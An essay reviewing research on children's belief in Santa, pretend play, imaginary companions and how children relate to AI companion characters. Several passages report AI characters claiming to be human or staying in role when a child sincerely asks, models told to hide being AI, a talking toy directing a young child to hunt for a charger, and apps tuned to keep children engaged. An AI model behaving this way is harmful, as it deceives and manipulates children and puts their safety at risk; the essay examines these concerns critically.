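Belief in Santa Claus is still very common. In *Why Santa but not witches?*, Yoo, Jiang and Rosengren (2025) surveyed 486 American parents of children aged 3 to 8. The parents reported that 88 percent of the children believed in Santa Claus, 69 percent in the Tooth Fairy and 65 percent in the Easter Bunny. Similar shares of parents encouraged these beliefs (85, 71 and 68 percent, respectively).

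However, encouragement can't be the whole explanation. Although 64 percent of parents discouraged belief in monsters, 55 percent of the children believed in them. Children must therefore get such beliefs from somewhere other than their parents' assurances. The figures don't show that discouragement fails, since some parents no doubt discouraged the belief because their child was already frightened.

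Kapitány and colleagues see family rituals as another kind of testimony. A family that puts a tree in the living room and leaves out a carrot for the reindeer acts as if a visitor were coming. The researchers had 176 Australian children aged 2 to 11 rate how real 13 figures were. Santa Claus, the Tooth Fairy and the Easter Bunny formed a group of their own, separate from fictional characters such as SpongeBob. But these three are also the figures that bring presents and that adults say are real, so the ratings cannot show how much the rituals contribute to children's belief.

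Belief in Santa Claus usually ends in middle childhood. McGill Office for Science and Society's *When Kids Learn the Truth About Santa, Anything Can Happen* cites a late-1970s study in a Texan university town in which 85 percent of 4-year-olds believed in him, compared with 65 percent of 6-year-olds and 25 percent of 8-year-olds. Belief in the Tooth Fairy rose sharply between 4 and 6, probably because children hear little about her until their teeth begin to fall out. Believing in her can also affect what children remember of her visits.

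*Debunking the Santa myth* (2024) surveyed 48 children aged 6 to 15 and 383 adults about how they had stopped believing in Santa. Both groups had stopped at about 8 on average, though the age varied widely. Most said that something other people told them had played a part, while some had noticed something or reasoned it out. But in *Encounter with reality* (1994), most of the 52 former believers interviewed had discovered the truth on their own, at about 7. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a child who hears a rumour at school and then catches his mother filling the stockings could truthfully give either answer.

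Children can be inventive in checking what they are told. The McGill article describes cousins who scattered flour at the foot of the chimney to catch Santa's footprints. Their parents got around the trap, but the children later saw them filling the stockings. Another child signed a letter to Santa with a nickname, and the reply was addressed to the child's full name.

### SmartBot and Ms. Shelby

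Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, tested whether children can tell what a machine has made from what a person has made. They saw 37 children aged 6 to 10 by video call and compared them with 49 adults aged 18 to 34. Despite the title, they did not test whether children accept false information.

The children first heard about a "SmartBot" and a human teacher, Ms. Shelby, both of whom could write texts and make pictures. They watched an experimenter type a request and SmartBot answer with a story about outer space. Then they saw 128 items, split equally among short texts, works of art, objects and faces, and said whether SmartBot or Ms. Shelby had made each one. The experimenters told them that exactly half came from SmartBot.

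Children were right 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and adults were right 59 percent of the time. Children did best with objects (54 percent) and worst with faces (43 percent), and they tended to attribute too many samples to the human. Children's accuracy did not improve with age. Those who used more technology at home did worse, perhaps because they were used to AI content or expected it to look more polished than these samples, which came from older models. The task would presumably be harder with today's models.

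Almost all of the children (95 percent) said SmartBot was not alive, and 22 percent said it had feelings. But about half said it could think for itself, make decisions and choose to do things. On a four-question measure of agency, which also asked whether it always gave correct information, SmartBot scored 0.43 out of 1 and Ms. Shelby 0.46. Age did not predict how much agency a child attributed to SmartBot.

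Langer and colleagues suggest that an AI without a body may blur the line between machine and person, and so delay the decline in such beliefs that other studies found with age. But the study had 37 children across a five-year age range, so it could have detected only a fairly strong effect of age. Ms. Shelby also averaged just 0.54 on the questions about experience (whether she was alive, had feelings, could be offended and had friends), when a real teacher should score close to 1. She was a character in a story too, and some children may have answered about her as a fictional character. If so, the similar agency scores are weak evidence that children credit a machine with as much agency as a living person.

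### The argument from testimony

These findings suggest an argument that children who are good at sorting real figures from made-up ones may still be misled by an AI character:

1. Children come to believe in beings they have never seen when people consistently tell them that these beings exist and they find apparent evidence for it.
2. An AI character provides both, by saying that it is real and by answering whatever the child says.
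3. Children can hold such beliefs while classifying most other figures correctly.

So skill at classification need not protect a child from believing a character's reality claims.

There is good evidence for the third premise in early childhood. In Sharon and Woolley's sorting task, the 5-year-olds were the best at recognising real figures, yet most of them also called Santa and the Easter Bunny real. Likewise, in the Candy Witch experiment, the more capable children were more convinced that the witch was real. But most children have stopped believing in Santa Claus by age 9, so the argument needs other examples for teenagers, who are the heaviest users of AI companions.

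Santa Claus and the Candy Witch both fit the first premise, but children heard about each from several sources. Two experimenters described the witch, and parents joined in. Parents, shops and a North American air defence command that "tracks" his sleigh all present Santa as real. Harris told the Gazette that children have "quite good antennae" for how far people agree about something. The claim that Princess Alice was there had much less support, and only about half the children believed it.

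That makes the second premise the weakest. Usually only the AI character itself claims to be real, and it does so inconsistently, since the characters Common Sense Media tested sometimes admitted they were not human. Parents and classmates are likely to say that it is a computer program. Young children may also discount what they see on a screen. Woolley and Ghossainy describe a study by Wright and colleagues (1994) in which 5-year-olds tended to think that televised events happened only on television, and could not tell whether even the news was real.

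Selective trust could work for or against the character. Langer and colleagues cite research in which preschoolers judged a computer by its past accuracy, and other work in which 5- and 6-year-olds sometimes preferred to get facts from a person rather than the internet. A chatbot that makes obvious mistakes should therefore lose a child's trust, but one that gets dinosaur names and spelling homework right would earn it, and the child might then also believe what it says about itself. This last step is a guess, because the experiments tested trust in names and facts, which a speaker can know without being honest about who it is.

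The character's replies are striking evidence, but they show only that something is answering. A child who knows that computers can talk can explain them another way. Many of the children in the SmartBot study evidently knew this, because they brought up "AI" themselves although the experimenters never used the term. But an adult had also told them that SmartBot was a bot, and its name was a further clue. When they had to work out for themselves who had made something, they guessed, and leaned towards the human.

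The argument is therefore strongest for a young child who meets a character without an adult's explanation, and for an older child whose character claims to be an ordinary person. Belief in Santa Claus also tends to end with help from others, such as an older sibling who reveals the secret or a parent who confesses. When a child talks to a character alone in her bedroom, there may be no one to tell her what it is except the character itself.

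## Pretend play and knowing when the game is on

The argument from testimony assumes that a child takes "I am real" as information. But if she and the character are playing, the words may be only a line in a story, and children often hear such lines without believing them. A 4-year-old whose father growls that he is a bear knows he is still her father. Talking to an AI character may be ordinary pretend play with a new kind of partner. To judge whether it is, we need to know what pretending involves and how children can tell when it is happening.

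### What pretending involves

Rakoczy (2003), in *The Development of Performing and Understanding Pretend Play*, explains pretending through a family whose members all put wooden blocks to their mouths. Adam, aged 3, gets a yellow block from his twin sister, who calls it an apple. He makes chewing movements in front of his mouth and says it is delicious. His baby brother bites a similar block to explore it. His grandfather, who has poor eyesight, mistakes one for an apple and tries to eat it. Another boy, Dadam, hates broccoli, so he throws it to the dog, puts a green block on his plate and chews to fool his mother.

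Only Adam is playing. He knows that the block is a block, treats it as an apple for fun, and openly stops short of biting it. Dadam also pretends, but he wants his mother to believe him, so he acts as realistically as he can. Because Adam pretends openly, other people can share a pretence frame with him, an understanding that what they say and do is part of a game and does not count as true outside it.

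It is still puzzling that Adam doesn't get confused, since at his age he is learning what things are and what people call them. The psychologist Alan Leslie (1987) explained this with a process he called decoupling. In his account, a child who sees her mother talk into a banana copies the thought "this is a telephone" and separates the copy from everything that would follow if she believed it. She then links the copy to her mother, whom she understands to be pretending that the banana is a telephone. The child's knowledge of bananas doesn't change. Leslie thought that this ability is innate.

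Paul Harris and Robert Kavanaugh (1993) gave an account in which the child has to do less. One player establishes a pretence by words or actions, such as that an empty carton contains milk. The other player remembers this as true only within the game, and works out the consequences from what she knows about real milk. In their experiments, a stuffed bear called Naughty Teddy poured pretend milk over a toy pig, and children had to say whether the pig was wet or dry. Harris and Kavanaugh concluded that children can follow such a game by 28 months. But in a later version with pictures, sixteen children of that age averaged only 1.56 correct choices out of 3, where guessing would give 1, and even at 37 months the average was 1.94.

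The two accounts differ over whether a child has to think about the pretender's mind. Leslie's critics hold that young children see pretending only as a way of behaving. In an experiment by Angeline Lillard (1998), a figure called Moe hopped like a kangaroo but was not trying to be like one. Children aged 4 to 6 still said he was pretending to be a kangaroo. Yet younger children seem to notice intentions when nobody asks them to explain. Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello (2006) showed 2-year-olds one person who pretended to write and another who tried to write but could not because the cap was on the pen. The children copied the pretence, but in the second case they took off the cap.

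Young children also do not find it odd for an object to pretend. When Lillard and colleagues (2000) asked children what various things can do, they said that only animate beings can think or breathe, but they did not limit pretending in the same way. A 4-year-old could therefore accept an AI character as a playmate without believing that it thinks, though she would still need some sign that it was playing.

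### How players show that it is a game

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson pointed out that animals need such signs when they play at fighting. A playful nip stands for a bite, and if the other animal takes it for a real one, the game becomes a fight. So the animals also have to signal that they are playing. Dogs do this by bowing, and rats by giving a high-pitched chirp.

Mothers also signal to their toddlers when they are pretending. Lillard and Witherington (2004) and later researchers compared how mothers behaved in front of their toddlers when really eating and when pretending to eat. When pretending, mothers moved faster, made sound effects, varied the pitch of their voices and smiled more broadly. They also looked the child in the eye, did the pretend action and then smiled, as if to show that it wasn't serious. Toddlers whose mothers did these things were more likely to smile back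 and join in. In a Japanese study of 20 mother-child pairs, 18-month-olds whose mothers gave more signals were better at understanding another person's pretending six months later.

Those toddlers knew their mothers well, but Ma and Lillard (2017), in *The evolutionary significance of pretend play*, tested whether 96 children aged 24 or 30 months could read a stranger's signals. The children watched videos of two women, one eating from a covered bowl and one pretending to, both with their hands cupped to hide any food. In the first experiment, the children had already seen that one bowl held snacks and the other was empty. Asked to point to the real snacks, they were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. But they may have recognised only the real eating and not the pretending, so in the second experiment the pretender's bowl held small toys, and the children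 had to find those. The younger group was right 66 percent of the time and the older group 81 percent. When the pretender's bowl was empty and the children had to say who was pretending, however, even the 30-month-olds failed. At this age, then, children can use the signals only when there is a real object to find.

A child must also be able to leave a game and come back. DiLalla and Watson (1988) interrupted preschoolers' play to see how they coped, and their work is part of the evidence that the boundary between fantasy and reality keeps developing during the preschool years. In *On the Transition from Pretence Play to Reality*, Golomb and Kuersten (1996) had 45 children aged 3 to 5 act out two set scenes and interrupted them at four fixed points. Some interruptions broke the unspoken rules of the game more than others. The type of interruption affected the children's responses most, and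 even young preschoolers switched freely between the game and ordinary life.

Children also expect other players to stick to the game. In one experiment, 3-year-olds protested when someone joined a pretend game and then used an object for its real purpose, but not when she did the same thing without having joined. So by age 3, children think that joining a pretend game obliges a player to follow its rules.

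### Acting without the signals

Unlike a mother who is pretending, film actors try to hide every sign that they are not really sad or in pain, as Dadam did with his broccoli, and they rely on the audience to know that it is a performance. Goldstein and Bloom (2015), in *Is It Oscar-Worthy?*, tested whether children aged 3 to 5 understand this.

Researchers filmed short scenes twice, once played realistically and once with the big gestures, wide smiles and sing-song voice of pretend play. In one scene an actor dropped a glass, and in another an actor's knee hurt. In the first study, 46 children and 10 adults watched eight pairs of scenes and said which version was better. Adults chose the realistic version, 4-year-olds favoured the exaggerated one, and 3- and 5-year-olds had no consistent opinion.

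"Better" is vague, so in the second study Goldstein and Bloom asked 44 children and 43 adults more precise questions. They first showed a clip from a television film in which a boy called Josh acted realistically. The table shows which version each group chose more often than chance.

| Age group | More like Josh's acting | Liked better | Harder to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-year-olds | Exaggerated | Neither | Neither |
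| 4-year-olds | Neither | Neither | Exaggerated |
| 5-year-olds | Realistic | Neither | Exaggerated |
| Adults | Realistic | Realistic | Neither |

Eleven of the fifteen 5-year-olds matched at least five of the six scenes correctly, compared with two 4-year-olds and none of the 3-year-olds. Yet the 5-year-olds thought exaggerated acting was harder than realistic acting. Goldstein and Bloom suggest that children may not see a realistic performance as a performance. If they think the woman's knee really hurts, then saying "ow" takes no skill. Another possibility, which Goldstein and Bloom acknowledge, is that children think anything bigger is harder. With about 15 children in each age group, the study is too small to show which explanation is right.

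Other work from the same laboratory supports the first explanation. Until about age 5, children almost always believe that actors feel what their characters feel. *Grounded in reality* (Lillard and Woolley, 2015) reports from one of these studies that children start to correct this belief between 3 and 5. But throughout the preschool years, children thought that people who exaggerated a feeling were more likely to be feeling it. Goldstein's project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, adds that children attributed a character's states to the performer even when the pretending was obvious.

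A broad smile and a silly voice help a 2-year-old see that someone is only pretending to eat, but a 4-year-old may take the same exaggeration as proof of strong emotion. A child can know that she is playing a game and still believe that her partner's feelings are real. If the same holds for text, a 4-year-old might find an AI character that gushes about how much it missed her more convincing than one that mentions it calmly.

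Older children and adults can recognize realistic acting as acting because they know its conventions, such as opening titles, theme music and laughter tracks. Goldstein and Bloom note that without these, adults also mistake acting for reality, as some did with the first radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*. An AI character resembles a realistic actor more than a pretending mother, and it often appears in the kind of window where teenagers also read messages from friends.

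### The case for treating AI role-play as a game

The claim that AI role-play is ordinary pretend play rests on four premises:

1. The child knows that a game is on.
2. Her partner knows it too.
3. Either of them can step out of the game.
4. Nothing said inside the game counts outside it.

If all four hold, a character's reality claim is an in-character statement and misleads nobody, any more than the father's growling does.

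Many conversations satisfy the first premise. A child who types "you're a dragon and I'm a knight" has set up the game herself, and if Harris is right, she will treat whatever follows from it as true only in the story. It is harder for her when the character adds facts of its own. If the dragon says it thinks about her while she is at school, she has to decide whether that belongs to the game, because she never agreed to it and it doesn't follow from anything she knows about dragons. A mother playing the dragon would help her decide with a look and a smile. Role-play chats have some conventions, such as putting a character's actions between asterisks, but "I missed you" reads the same in a story as in a message from a friend.

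Some conversations never begin as games, such as the one between "Emma" and the helpline character. In those conversations the first premise is false, so the other three hardly matter.

As for the second premise, it is hard to say what it would mean for a language model to know that it is playing, but we can check whether its replies change when the user stops playing. A father pretending to be a bear drops the role at once if his daughter falls and hurts her knee. Some models can also continue a story and still say what they are when asked plainly, while others stay in character. The instructions that create a character don't settle whether the model is playing, because "You are Jane, aged 20" could introduce a character in a novel or a false identity. The child has no reason to suspect that her partner lacks this information, because she is used to playmates who joined the game knowingly.

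The third premise fails most clearly in practice. Golomb and Kuersten's preschoolers showed that children can do their part in stepping out of a game. Whether an AI character does its part depends on its training and instructions. In tests by Gausen and colleagues, models instructed to hide that they were AI almost never acknowledged it. When a game between two children gets frightening, one can say "I'm not playing any more" and the other answers as himself. A child talking to an AI character can always close the app, but closing it doesn't get her an answer from outside the game.

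An AI character that keeps insisting on its human life story when a child questions it behaves, as far as she can tell, like Dadam with his green block, even if nobody at the company set out to deceive her. Actors also stay in character without stopping to reassure the audience, but theatregoers have other signs that the play is pretend. They bought tickets, and the actor whose Hamlet has just died gets up and bows at the end.

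Strictly speaking, the fourth premise is false even of games between people. Feelings carry over from a game into real life, as they did for the children who were afraid of a monster they had just called pretend. General knowledge can carry over too. Sutherland and Friedman (2012) introduced preschoolers to a puppet called a "nerp", which pretended to enjoy a cherry and dislike a carrot. They then put the puppet away and showed the children a photograph of a real animal, a loris. The children's answers suggested that they had learned something about real nerps from the game. Learning from play is sensible, since adults often use play to teach, but it means a child may also learn from a character what friends or girlfriends are supposed to do.

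The evidence supports the premise better for the particular things that players make up. In an experiment by Woolley and Phelps (1994), a child and an experimenter imagined that a box contained a sock. When a second experimenter came in who needed a real sock, most children did not offer her the box. Jarrett (2009) reports that Deena Weisberg and Paul Bloom found that 3- and 4-year-olds playing with a bear, a doll and a pile of blocks also kept one game's inventions out of another.

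Saved memories can undo this separation. Many companion products store details from past conversations and supply them to the model in later ones. Suppose a girl plays a runaway on Monday and says that her father locks her in the cellar. If the software stores this as a fact about the user, the character may bring it up on Thursday while they are discussing her homework. A human playmate would remember how the game began. Children as young as three and a half understand that someone who was absent when the players decided what an object would stand for cannot know what they chose. A model that receives the line about the cellar without the start of the story also lacks that context, but it may reply as if it had it.

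The argument therefore holds for some conversations, such as when a child starts a dragon story and the model stops playing the dragon when she asks. It gets weaker as the character supplies more of the facts, stays in role when questioned and carries material over from one day to the next. Growing up solves only part of the problem. By about age 8, children can explain what a pretender intends, so a 14-year-old understands pretence well enough, but she may not know that this particular partner is pretending.

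### "But are you really real?"

Suppose a 7-year-old is exploring a haunted castle with an AI ghost, and mid-story she types, "But are you really real?" She could still be playing, since characters in stories ask ghosts this. She could also sincerely want to know who or what is writing to her. The wording alone does not show which she means, especially since "real" has several senses.

A child who asks an AI character whether it is real may not have decided herself. The children who opened Johnson and Harris's box, and then admitted to having wondered whether the fairy was inside, were similarly unsure. Asking within the game is an easy way to check, because she doesn't have to admit any doubt and the story can go on whatever the answer is. She may also ask because she enjoys not knowing, at least for a while. Bateson described games that players build around the question "Is this play?"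 rather than the assurance that it is. He had initiation rites in mind, but a good ghost story gives the same kind of thrill.

A parent in the room might hear the girl drop her explorer's voice or see her look up from the screen with a worried face. The model receives only her typed words, so it has to rely on weaker evidence. One clue is whether the question fits the plot, as it would in a haunted castle but not in the middle of a pretend tea party. Another is whom she addresses. "Ghost, are you real?" stays within the story, whereas "are you a person or a computer?" is about the conversation itself. Children also step out of games to give directions, such as "pretend you can't see me", and a question that comes with such directions is probably outside the game too.

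Her reaction to the answer is more informative. If the ghost says it is as real as the moonlight and she asks again, she evidently wanted something other than a line from the story. If it says it is a computer program, she might answer "I know, but pretend you're not", which would show that she knew all along that they were pretending. If she stops typing, the question was probably sincere, though she may just be annoyed that the ghost spoiled the scene.

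Her later behavior is also ambiguous, because a girl who lays a place for the ghost at dinner may still be playing. The experiment with the sock suggests a better test, in which somebody outside the game has a practical need. Her mother could say that she is buying food for the birthday party and needs to know exactly how many guests will eat. A child who then counts the ghost is more likely to believe in it than one who tells her brother about it with a grin.

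Almost all of this evidence comes from young children. A 15-year-old can ask the same question as a joke, or ask it sincerely but pretend to be joking to avoid looking naive. The transcript might be identical either way, and her parents are less likely than a young child's to be in the room.

When nobody can tell whether a child's question is sincere or part of the game, wrongly treating it as sincere does less harm than wrongly treating it as play. A sincere answer interrupts the story for a sentence or two. Golomb and Kuersten's results suggest that even preschoolers can recover from that, although a clumsy interruption may do more harm than a brief one. But if the child was sincere, answering as part of the game tells her something false just when she is trying to find out the truth.

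## Imaginary companions compared with AI characters

Having an imaginary companion is the kind of pretend play most like talking to an AI character. An imaginary companion is an invisible friend, or a toy with a lasting personality, that a child invents and interacts with over time. Like many AI characters, it has a name and a history, and the child may confide in it for months. One boy's companion, Nobby, was an invisible 160-year-old businessman who visited between trips to Portland and Seattle whenever the boy wanted to talk things over. Unlike a child talking to an AI character, though, the boy had to make up Nobby's side of the conversation.

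### How many children have one

Estimates of how many children have imaginary companions depend mostly on whether toys count. Margret Svendsen's classic definition (1934) covers only invisible characters that a child names and then plays with or talks about for at least several months. Many researchers now include toys that a child treats as having a personality. *Imaginary Companions* (Taylor and Mottweiler, 2008) reports that about 65 percent of children have a companion of some kind by age 7, but only 37 percent have an invisible one. In *Imagining Others' Minds*, 51 percent of the children reported a toy companion and 21 percent an invisible one, for a total of 72 percent.

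Fewer children report having imaginary companions as they move through middle childhood. *Children's play with their imaginary companions* (Majors and Baines, 2017) cites a British survey of nearly 1,800 children aged 5 to 12, in which 43 percent of 6-year-olds said they currently had a companion, compared with 19 percent of 10-year-olds. Secrecy may explain part of the drop, since older children sometimes deny having a companion on a questionnaire and admit to one later.

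Reported rates of imaginary companions also vary between countries. Davis, Fernyhough and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-national study examining imaginary companions and face pareidolia*, asked 291 adults about their childhoods. Thirty percent of the British participants remembered an invisible companion, compared with 8 percent of the Chinese participants. Slightly more Chinese than British participants remembered a toy with a personality (31 percent versus 25 percent).

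### What children know about their companions

After their experiments with boxes, Harris and colleagues suggested that children may get confused when an imagined creature arouses strong feelings and seems to be outside their heads. Both are true of an imaginary companion, so Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson (1993), in *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions*, studied 12 four-year-olds who had companions and 15 who did not.

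Each child used a toy telephone to invite a friend to the laboratory. Children with imaginary companions called them readily, except for two who said their companions had already come with them. The other children had to call a real friend and pretend that the friend had arrived. Many needed coaxing, and two refused. The experimenter then asked who could see and touch the friend.

Taylor and colleagues concluded that when children say an imaginary companion can be seen or touched, the answer is part of the game, not a sign of confusion. Eleven of the 12 children with companions said that they or the experimenter could see or touch the friend. So did 10 of the 13 children who were pretending about a real friend, although they plainly knew that the friend was somewhere else. Taylor and colleagues recommended having a second experimenter who has taken no part in the pretence ask these questions.

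About seven months later, the team tested 12 children with imaginary companions (nine from the first round and three new ones) and 14 without. In one task, children had to say which of two boys, one with a real cookie and one pretending to have a cookie, could eat it or save it for the next day. In another, they judged whether the events in pictures, such as a pig playing the banjo, could happen in real life. Children with companions averaged 3.4 correct answers out of 5 about the cookies, compared with 2.9 for the others. They said an average of 0.8 of the five impossible events could happen, compared with 1.2 for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

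With groups of 12 and 14 children, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, of more than one standard deviation. The picture scores don't rule out that children with companions make nearly one more mistake in five than the others, or nearly two fewer. Still, both averages slightly favoured the children with companions. Similarly, Sharon and Woolley's larger study linked more fantasy play to better sorting.

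Children's unprompted remarks are better evidence. In about 40 percent of the interviews Taylor and her colleagues conducted over the years, the child remarked that the companion was pretend. When an interviewer asked how they had met their companions, one 4-year-old answered, "I didn't. I made it up," and another said, "Her is a fake animal." Taylor and Mottweiler also searched the interviews of 86 children with invisible friends for signs of confusion and found none in 83. Two children were a little unclear, and one seemed to think her companion was real. The psychologist Tracy Gleason told the radio programme Science Friday that she had never met a child who was unclear about whether the companion was pretend.

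These figures may be somewhat too reassuring, because the interviewers usually began by asking whether the child had a "pretend friend", and a child who believed her companion was real should say no. In the 1993 study, the youngest child did say no, but on hearing the name Bla-Bla replied at once, "Bla-Bla is my friend." The experimenter knew to ask only because a parent had mentioned Bla-Bla, and three of the 12 parents didn't know their child had a companion. The interviewers could therefore have missed some children who believed in their companions. But that wouldn't explain why many children volunteered that they had made their companions up.

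### Companions that won't obey

Children often describe their imaginary companions as bossy, argumentative or unreliable, though they could presumably invent friends who always do as they want. One child told researchers, "She hits me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair." Children also have strong feelings about their companions. One man remembered having two invisible friends, Hood and Bing, between the ages of 3 and 5. Hood was always available, but Bing was cleverer and funnier and often too busy to play. The boy used to talk with Hood about what Bing might be doing, and he longed for Bing to come.

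Taylor, Hodges and Kohányi (2003), in *The Illusion of Independent Agency*, looked for the same experience in adults, who can describe it better. The illusion is the sense that a character one has invented thinks, speaks or acts on its own. Of the 50 fiction writers they interviewed, 92 percent reported at least some experience of it, but this includes 22 whose experience was minimal, and only five had it extensively. One writer said that writing was like taking dictation. Another felt followed by two of the characters on the way to the grocery store. In a later survey of 181 professional writers, Foxwell, Alderson-Day and colleagues found that writers differed in how separate their characters felt from them.

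Taylor and colleagues think that practice produces the illusion. A learner driver has to think about every gear change, but with experience can change gear while talking. Similarly, a child who imagines the same friend every day may stop noticing that she is doing it, so the friend's words seem to come by themselves. Published writers, who had presumably practised more, reported the illusion more strongly than unpublished ones, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Another, simpler explanation for children is that a disobedient friend makes a better story and can take the blame for things the child did.

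Whatever the cause, a character can feel independent to its inventor even though the inventor knows it is not real. J. K. Rowling told a radio interviewer that by the time she wondered why her hero was a boy, it was "too late to make Harry Harriet", but this does not suggest that she believes Harry Potter is real.

### Companions in adolescence

Some young people still have imaginary companions as teenagers. In the 1990s, the German psychologist Inge Seiffge-Krenke studied the imaginary friends that adolescents address in their diaries. She found them mainly among socially competent and creative teenagers, and concluded that they did not replace real friends. Tucker, in *Playing Those Mind Games, Forever*, describes a study of 152 young people in Portland whose circumstances put them at high risk of later problems. Thirteen of them had imaginary companions at age 12. At 18, those 13 were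 doing better on average than the rest, judging by school graduation, trouble with the police, illegal drugs and psychological diagnoses. The group is too small to show that the companions helped, but the result does not support the idea that they are a bad sign.

A girl who writes to an imaginary friend in her diary must write any reply herself, whereas if she writes to an AI character, software generates the reply.

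### Imaginary friends, television characters and AI characters

Children also become attached to characters that other people have invented. A 6-year-old can love a television character, for example. Researchers call this a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with someone a person knows only through the media. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) recounts that Horton and Wohl introduced the idea to explain audiences' feelings for celebrities and fictional characters. Viewers can have such feelings while fully aware that they have never met the character.

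The table compares the three kinds of attachment.

| | Imaginary companion | Television character | AI character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who invents it? | The child | Writers and performers | A company or another user, sometimes the child in part |
| Who controls it? | The child, though it may not feel that way | Writers and performers | The model and its instructions, with the child steering |
| Does it reply? | Only in the child's imagination | No, though it may address the audience | Yes |
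| Can it say something the child did not expect? | It can seem to | Yes, but the same thing to every viewer | Yes, and in response to this child |
| Who profits? | Nobody, except perhaps a toy maker | Broadcasters and merchandisers | The operator, often more the longer she stays |
| How does it end? | The child drops, forgets or replaces it | The series ends or the viewer loses interest | The user leaves, or the company changes or withdraws it |

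Children take material for their companions from the world around them, but they choose what to borrow. One child in the 1993 study, for example, based a companion on a cousin in another state. In Rosbach (2025), *New book from Ecampus researcher explores the psychology of imaginary friends*, the psychologist Naomi Aguiar says that imaginary friends draw only on their inventors' own thoughts and experiences, whereas chatbots draw on vast amounts of online material.

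A teenager who creates her own AI character chooses its name, age and temperament, but she does not write its replies. Yuen, in *AI chatbots want to be friends — or more — with your kid*, describes creating a character called Devin on the app Replika. In their first conversation, which lasted half an hour, Devin told her it was drawn to her "in every way that matters".

Imaginary companions often disobey the children who control them, whereas AI characters tend to agree with children, who have much less control over them. *What Do Parents Need to Know About AI Character Chatbots*, from the University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus, explains that these characters keep adapting to the user's wishes and are more agreeable than ordinary chatbots. But an agreeable character can still direct a child. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*,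 describe two children, aged 5 and 6, who played with a talking stuffed toy they called Gremmy. When its battery ran out, it told the 5-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that he ask an adult, and he began searching the house. If the toy had been silent, he would have had to imagine that demand himself.

Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues (2026) interviewed only ten parents for *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*, and the parents were reacting to descriptions and storyboards rather than a product. They thought an AI that could play characters and respond to a child could help families play together, but they also worried that their children would lose imagination and creativity.

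Profit affects what an AI character says. Aguiar says that chatbots respond in ways designed to keep people on the app. A child's invisible friend may also beg her to stay in bed and play, but no one makes money if she does. *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), by the campaign group Public Citizen, reports that Character.AI marketed its characters as "AI that feels alive", and that one advertisement showed several of them as real people working in an office.

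Relationships with imaginary companions and AI characters also end differently. At the follow-up in the 1993 study, seven of the 12 children still played with the same companion. One boy explained that his companion Tompy had been a good friend but was defective and had died. He had brought his new companion, a small mouse named Gadget. Children tend to finish with a companion at their own pace and replace it when they like. By contrast, Character.AI removed open-ended chat for everyone under 18, as Axios' *AI companions* (2026) notes. The company made that decision for all its teenage users at once, including those attached to a character.

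### Are AI characters the new imaginary friends?

People who write about AI companions often call them the new imaginary friends. Aura, which sells online safety software to families, used the phrase in a 2025 report on young people, according to Axios. The Institute for Family Studies' *AI Chatbots for Kids* predicts a sharp rise in "digital imaginary friends" because more than half of children under 4 have their own tablet, but having a tablet does not mean that a child has an AI companion.

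Comparisons between AI characters and imaginary companions usually come with a warning, but the research on imaginary companions is mostly reassuring, so parents would have less to worry about if the two were alike. Children who have imaginary companions tend to be more sociable, less shy and better at understanding other people than children who don't. Majors and Baines surveyed 264 parents, and 88 percent saw no disadvantages, though the parents were volunteers and many had heard about the study on the radio.

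Children may want the same things from an AI character as from an imaginary companion. Both are available at any hour, keep a child company and listen to things she wouldn't tell her parents. But children don't make up what an AI character says, as they do with an imaginary companion, and the reassuring findings about imaginary companions may depend on that difference.

A child with an imaginary companion supplies both sides of the conversation, and interviews suggest that the child usually knows this. "I just made him up in my head," said one 5-year-old. If children know that their companions are pretend because they invented them, they may still believe in characters that someone else invented. This may have been true of the children in the 1993 study. Parents reported that 26 of the 27 believed Santa Claus was very real, and that about half believed strongly in at least one cartoon or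 film character. Several of the same children told the experimenter that their own companions were only pretend. This contrast is suggestive but not conclusive, because parents reported one belief and children the other, and because adults tell children that Santa Claus is real but don't do the same for imaginary companions.

*My Neighbor* (Moriguchi and Shinohara, 2012) came closer to testing a companion that the child had not invented. An adult introduced an invisible being, and children attributed biological and mental properties to it, especially if they had imaginary companions of their own. But they may have been playing along with the adult, as the children with the toy telephone were.

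The first of two good objections to the authorship argument is that children may have other ways of knowing that an imaginary companion is pretend. The companion never moves a cup or answers the door, and a parent who lays a place for it probably does so with a smile. A child could learn from these clues even if she had forgotten inventing the companion. AI characters would still differ, because their words appear on a screen where anyone can read them.

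The second objection is that disobedient imaginary companions don't seem to fool children, so a program's unexpected replies need not fool them either. This is partly right, but an imaginary companion can only supply answers that the child could have come up with herself. Davies (2016), in *I Just Started Pretending They Were There*, interviewed seven children aged 7 to 10 and found that most of their companions helped with schoolwork, sometimes by supplying answers. An AI character can tell a child the capital of Mongolia even if she has never heard of the country. She could correctly conclude that the answer came from outside her own mind and still wrongly conclude that it came from a person.

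### Which findings carry over

Some of the findings about imaginary companions should hold no matter who invents the character. Strong feelings about an imaginary companion or an AI character don't show that a child thinks it is real. A child who describes a character as having a will of its own isn't necessarily confused either, since novelists do that too.

Nearly all children know their imaginary companion is pretend, but this finding is much less safe to apply to AI characters, because the children studied had made up their companions themselves. The same caution applies to the benefits of having an imaginary companion. Harris has argued that imagining what another being thinks and feels gives children practice in taking other points of view. If so, a child talking to an AI character may get less practice, because the character's thoughts and feelings are supplied for her, though she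 still has to respond to them. Imaginary companions may also not produce these benefits at all, and sociable, imaginative children may simply be more likely to invent companions.

Psychologists worried about this loss of practice before today's chatbots existed. When The New York Times reported on Hello Barbie, a talking doll, researchers feared that the doll might keep children from imagining wildly enough. "Imaginary companions aren't constrained," Gleason told the paper. More recently, a writer for the newspaper removed the voice box from Grem, an AI toy, and left the silent toy in the playroom. Her sons invented a game in which they tickled each other on the knee to win guardianship of it, then threw Grem in the air and chanted for television. This was one morning in one family, so it proves little about how silent toys affect children's play.

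Researchers could test the authorship argument. Half the children would design an AI character, and the other half would meet a ready-made one that ran on the same model. An interviewer who had taken no part in the conversation would then ask each child whether a person was typing the replies. If authorship protects children from this mistake, those who designed the character should say yes less often. The researchers could then have the character mention something that no child in the study could have known, and the interviewer would repeat the question.

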